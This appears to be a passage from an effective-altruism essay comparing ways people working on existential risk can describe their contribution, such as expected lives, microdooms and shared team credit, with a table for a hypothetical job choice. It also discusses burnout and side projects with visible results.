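People also describe their contribution as a number of expected lives, a share in a team's success, one future among many, or a job worth doing well. An invented example can test whether these descriptions affect what someone should do. Existential risk starts at 20%, and a woman has two job offers. One is from a large programme whose 1,000 employees together lower the risk by one percentage point, and she would lower it by two more microdooms. The other is from a team of ten that has lowered the risk by 50 microdooms,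 and she would lower it by another four.

| How she describes her contribution | Large programme | Small team | Better job by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected present lives saved | 16,600 | 33,200 | Small team |
| Futures rescued, out of a million | 2 | 4 | Small team |
| Bits added to the log-odds | 0.000018 | 0.000036 | Small team |
| Equal share of the team's result, in microdooms | about 10 | about 5 | Large programme |
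| Chance that her team prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 100 | 1 in 18,500 | Large programme |
| Doing the work well whatever happens | depends on her skills | depends on her skills | Undecided |

Expected value and the first three descriptions all favour the small team. Of these descriptions, expected lives are the most vivid but also the easiest to misunderstand, because "33,200 lives" sounds like people she will actually save, when she will almost certainly save nobody. Counting futures makes this clear, and it ranks the options correctly if she subtracts the futures her work would ruin and the rescued futures are equally good.

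Sharing the credit equally gives her the wrong answer when she is choosing between employers, because most of the large programme's success doesn't depend on her. It may still be a good way to feel about a job she already has. Nurses and firefighters take pride in what their hospital or station achieves, and few of them work out what would have happened without them.

Doing the work well is probably the most durable of these motives, because people can succeed at it every week and later events can't undo that success. But people can also do useless work well, so they would need to choose a job by its expected effect, judge their days by the quality of their work, and check every year or two that the job still makes sense.

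### Wanting to have helped

None of these descriptions will satisfy someone who, like the donor Alex, wants a high chance of having helped. One participant in an online discussion among effective altruists thought that if people lower the risk and humanity dies out anyway, they can congratulate themselves on a good fight, but that this isn't worth much.

People who feel this way have good reason to choose different work, or to do other work as well. Someone who spends most of the week on existential risk could also teach, volunteer at a food bank, or donate part of her income to buy bed nets, and see results, or at least reasonably expect them.

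Greenberg favours this kind of mixture in life generally. He thinks people value several things for their own sake, and that the ones they neglect feel increasingly pressing until they attend to them. He considers such neglect one route to burnout. *What does it do to your daily life*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says people can resist the danger and still live fully in the time they have.

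A separate project takes time away from work on existential risk, but the loss may be small. Someone who spends a tenth of her working time on one makes up the loss if it keeps her in the field about 11% longer, so that a ten-year career lasts just over 11 years. This assumes that her later work is as useful as her earlier work. For someone among the 45% who have thought about cutting back or leaving, spending an afternoon a week on work with visible results could easily extend her career by that much.
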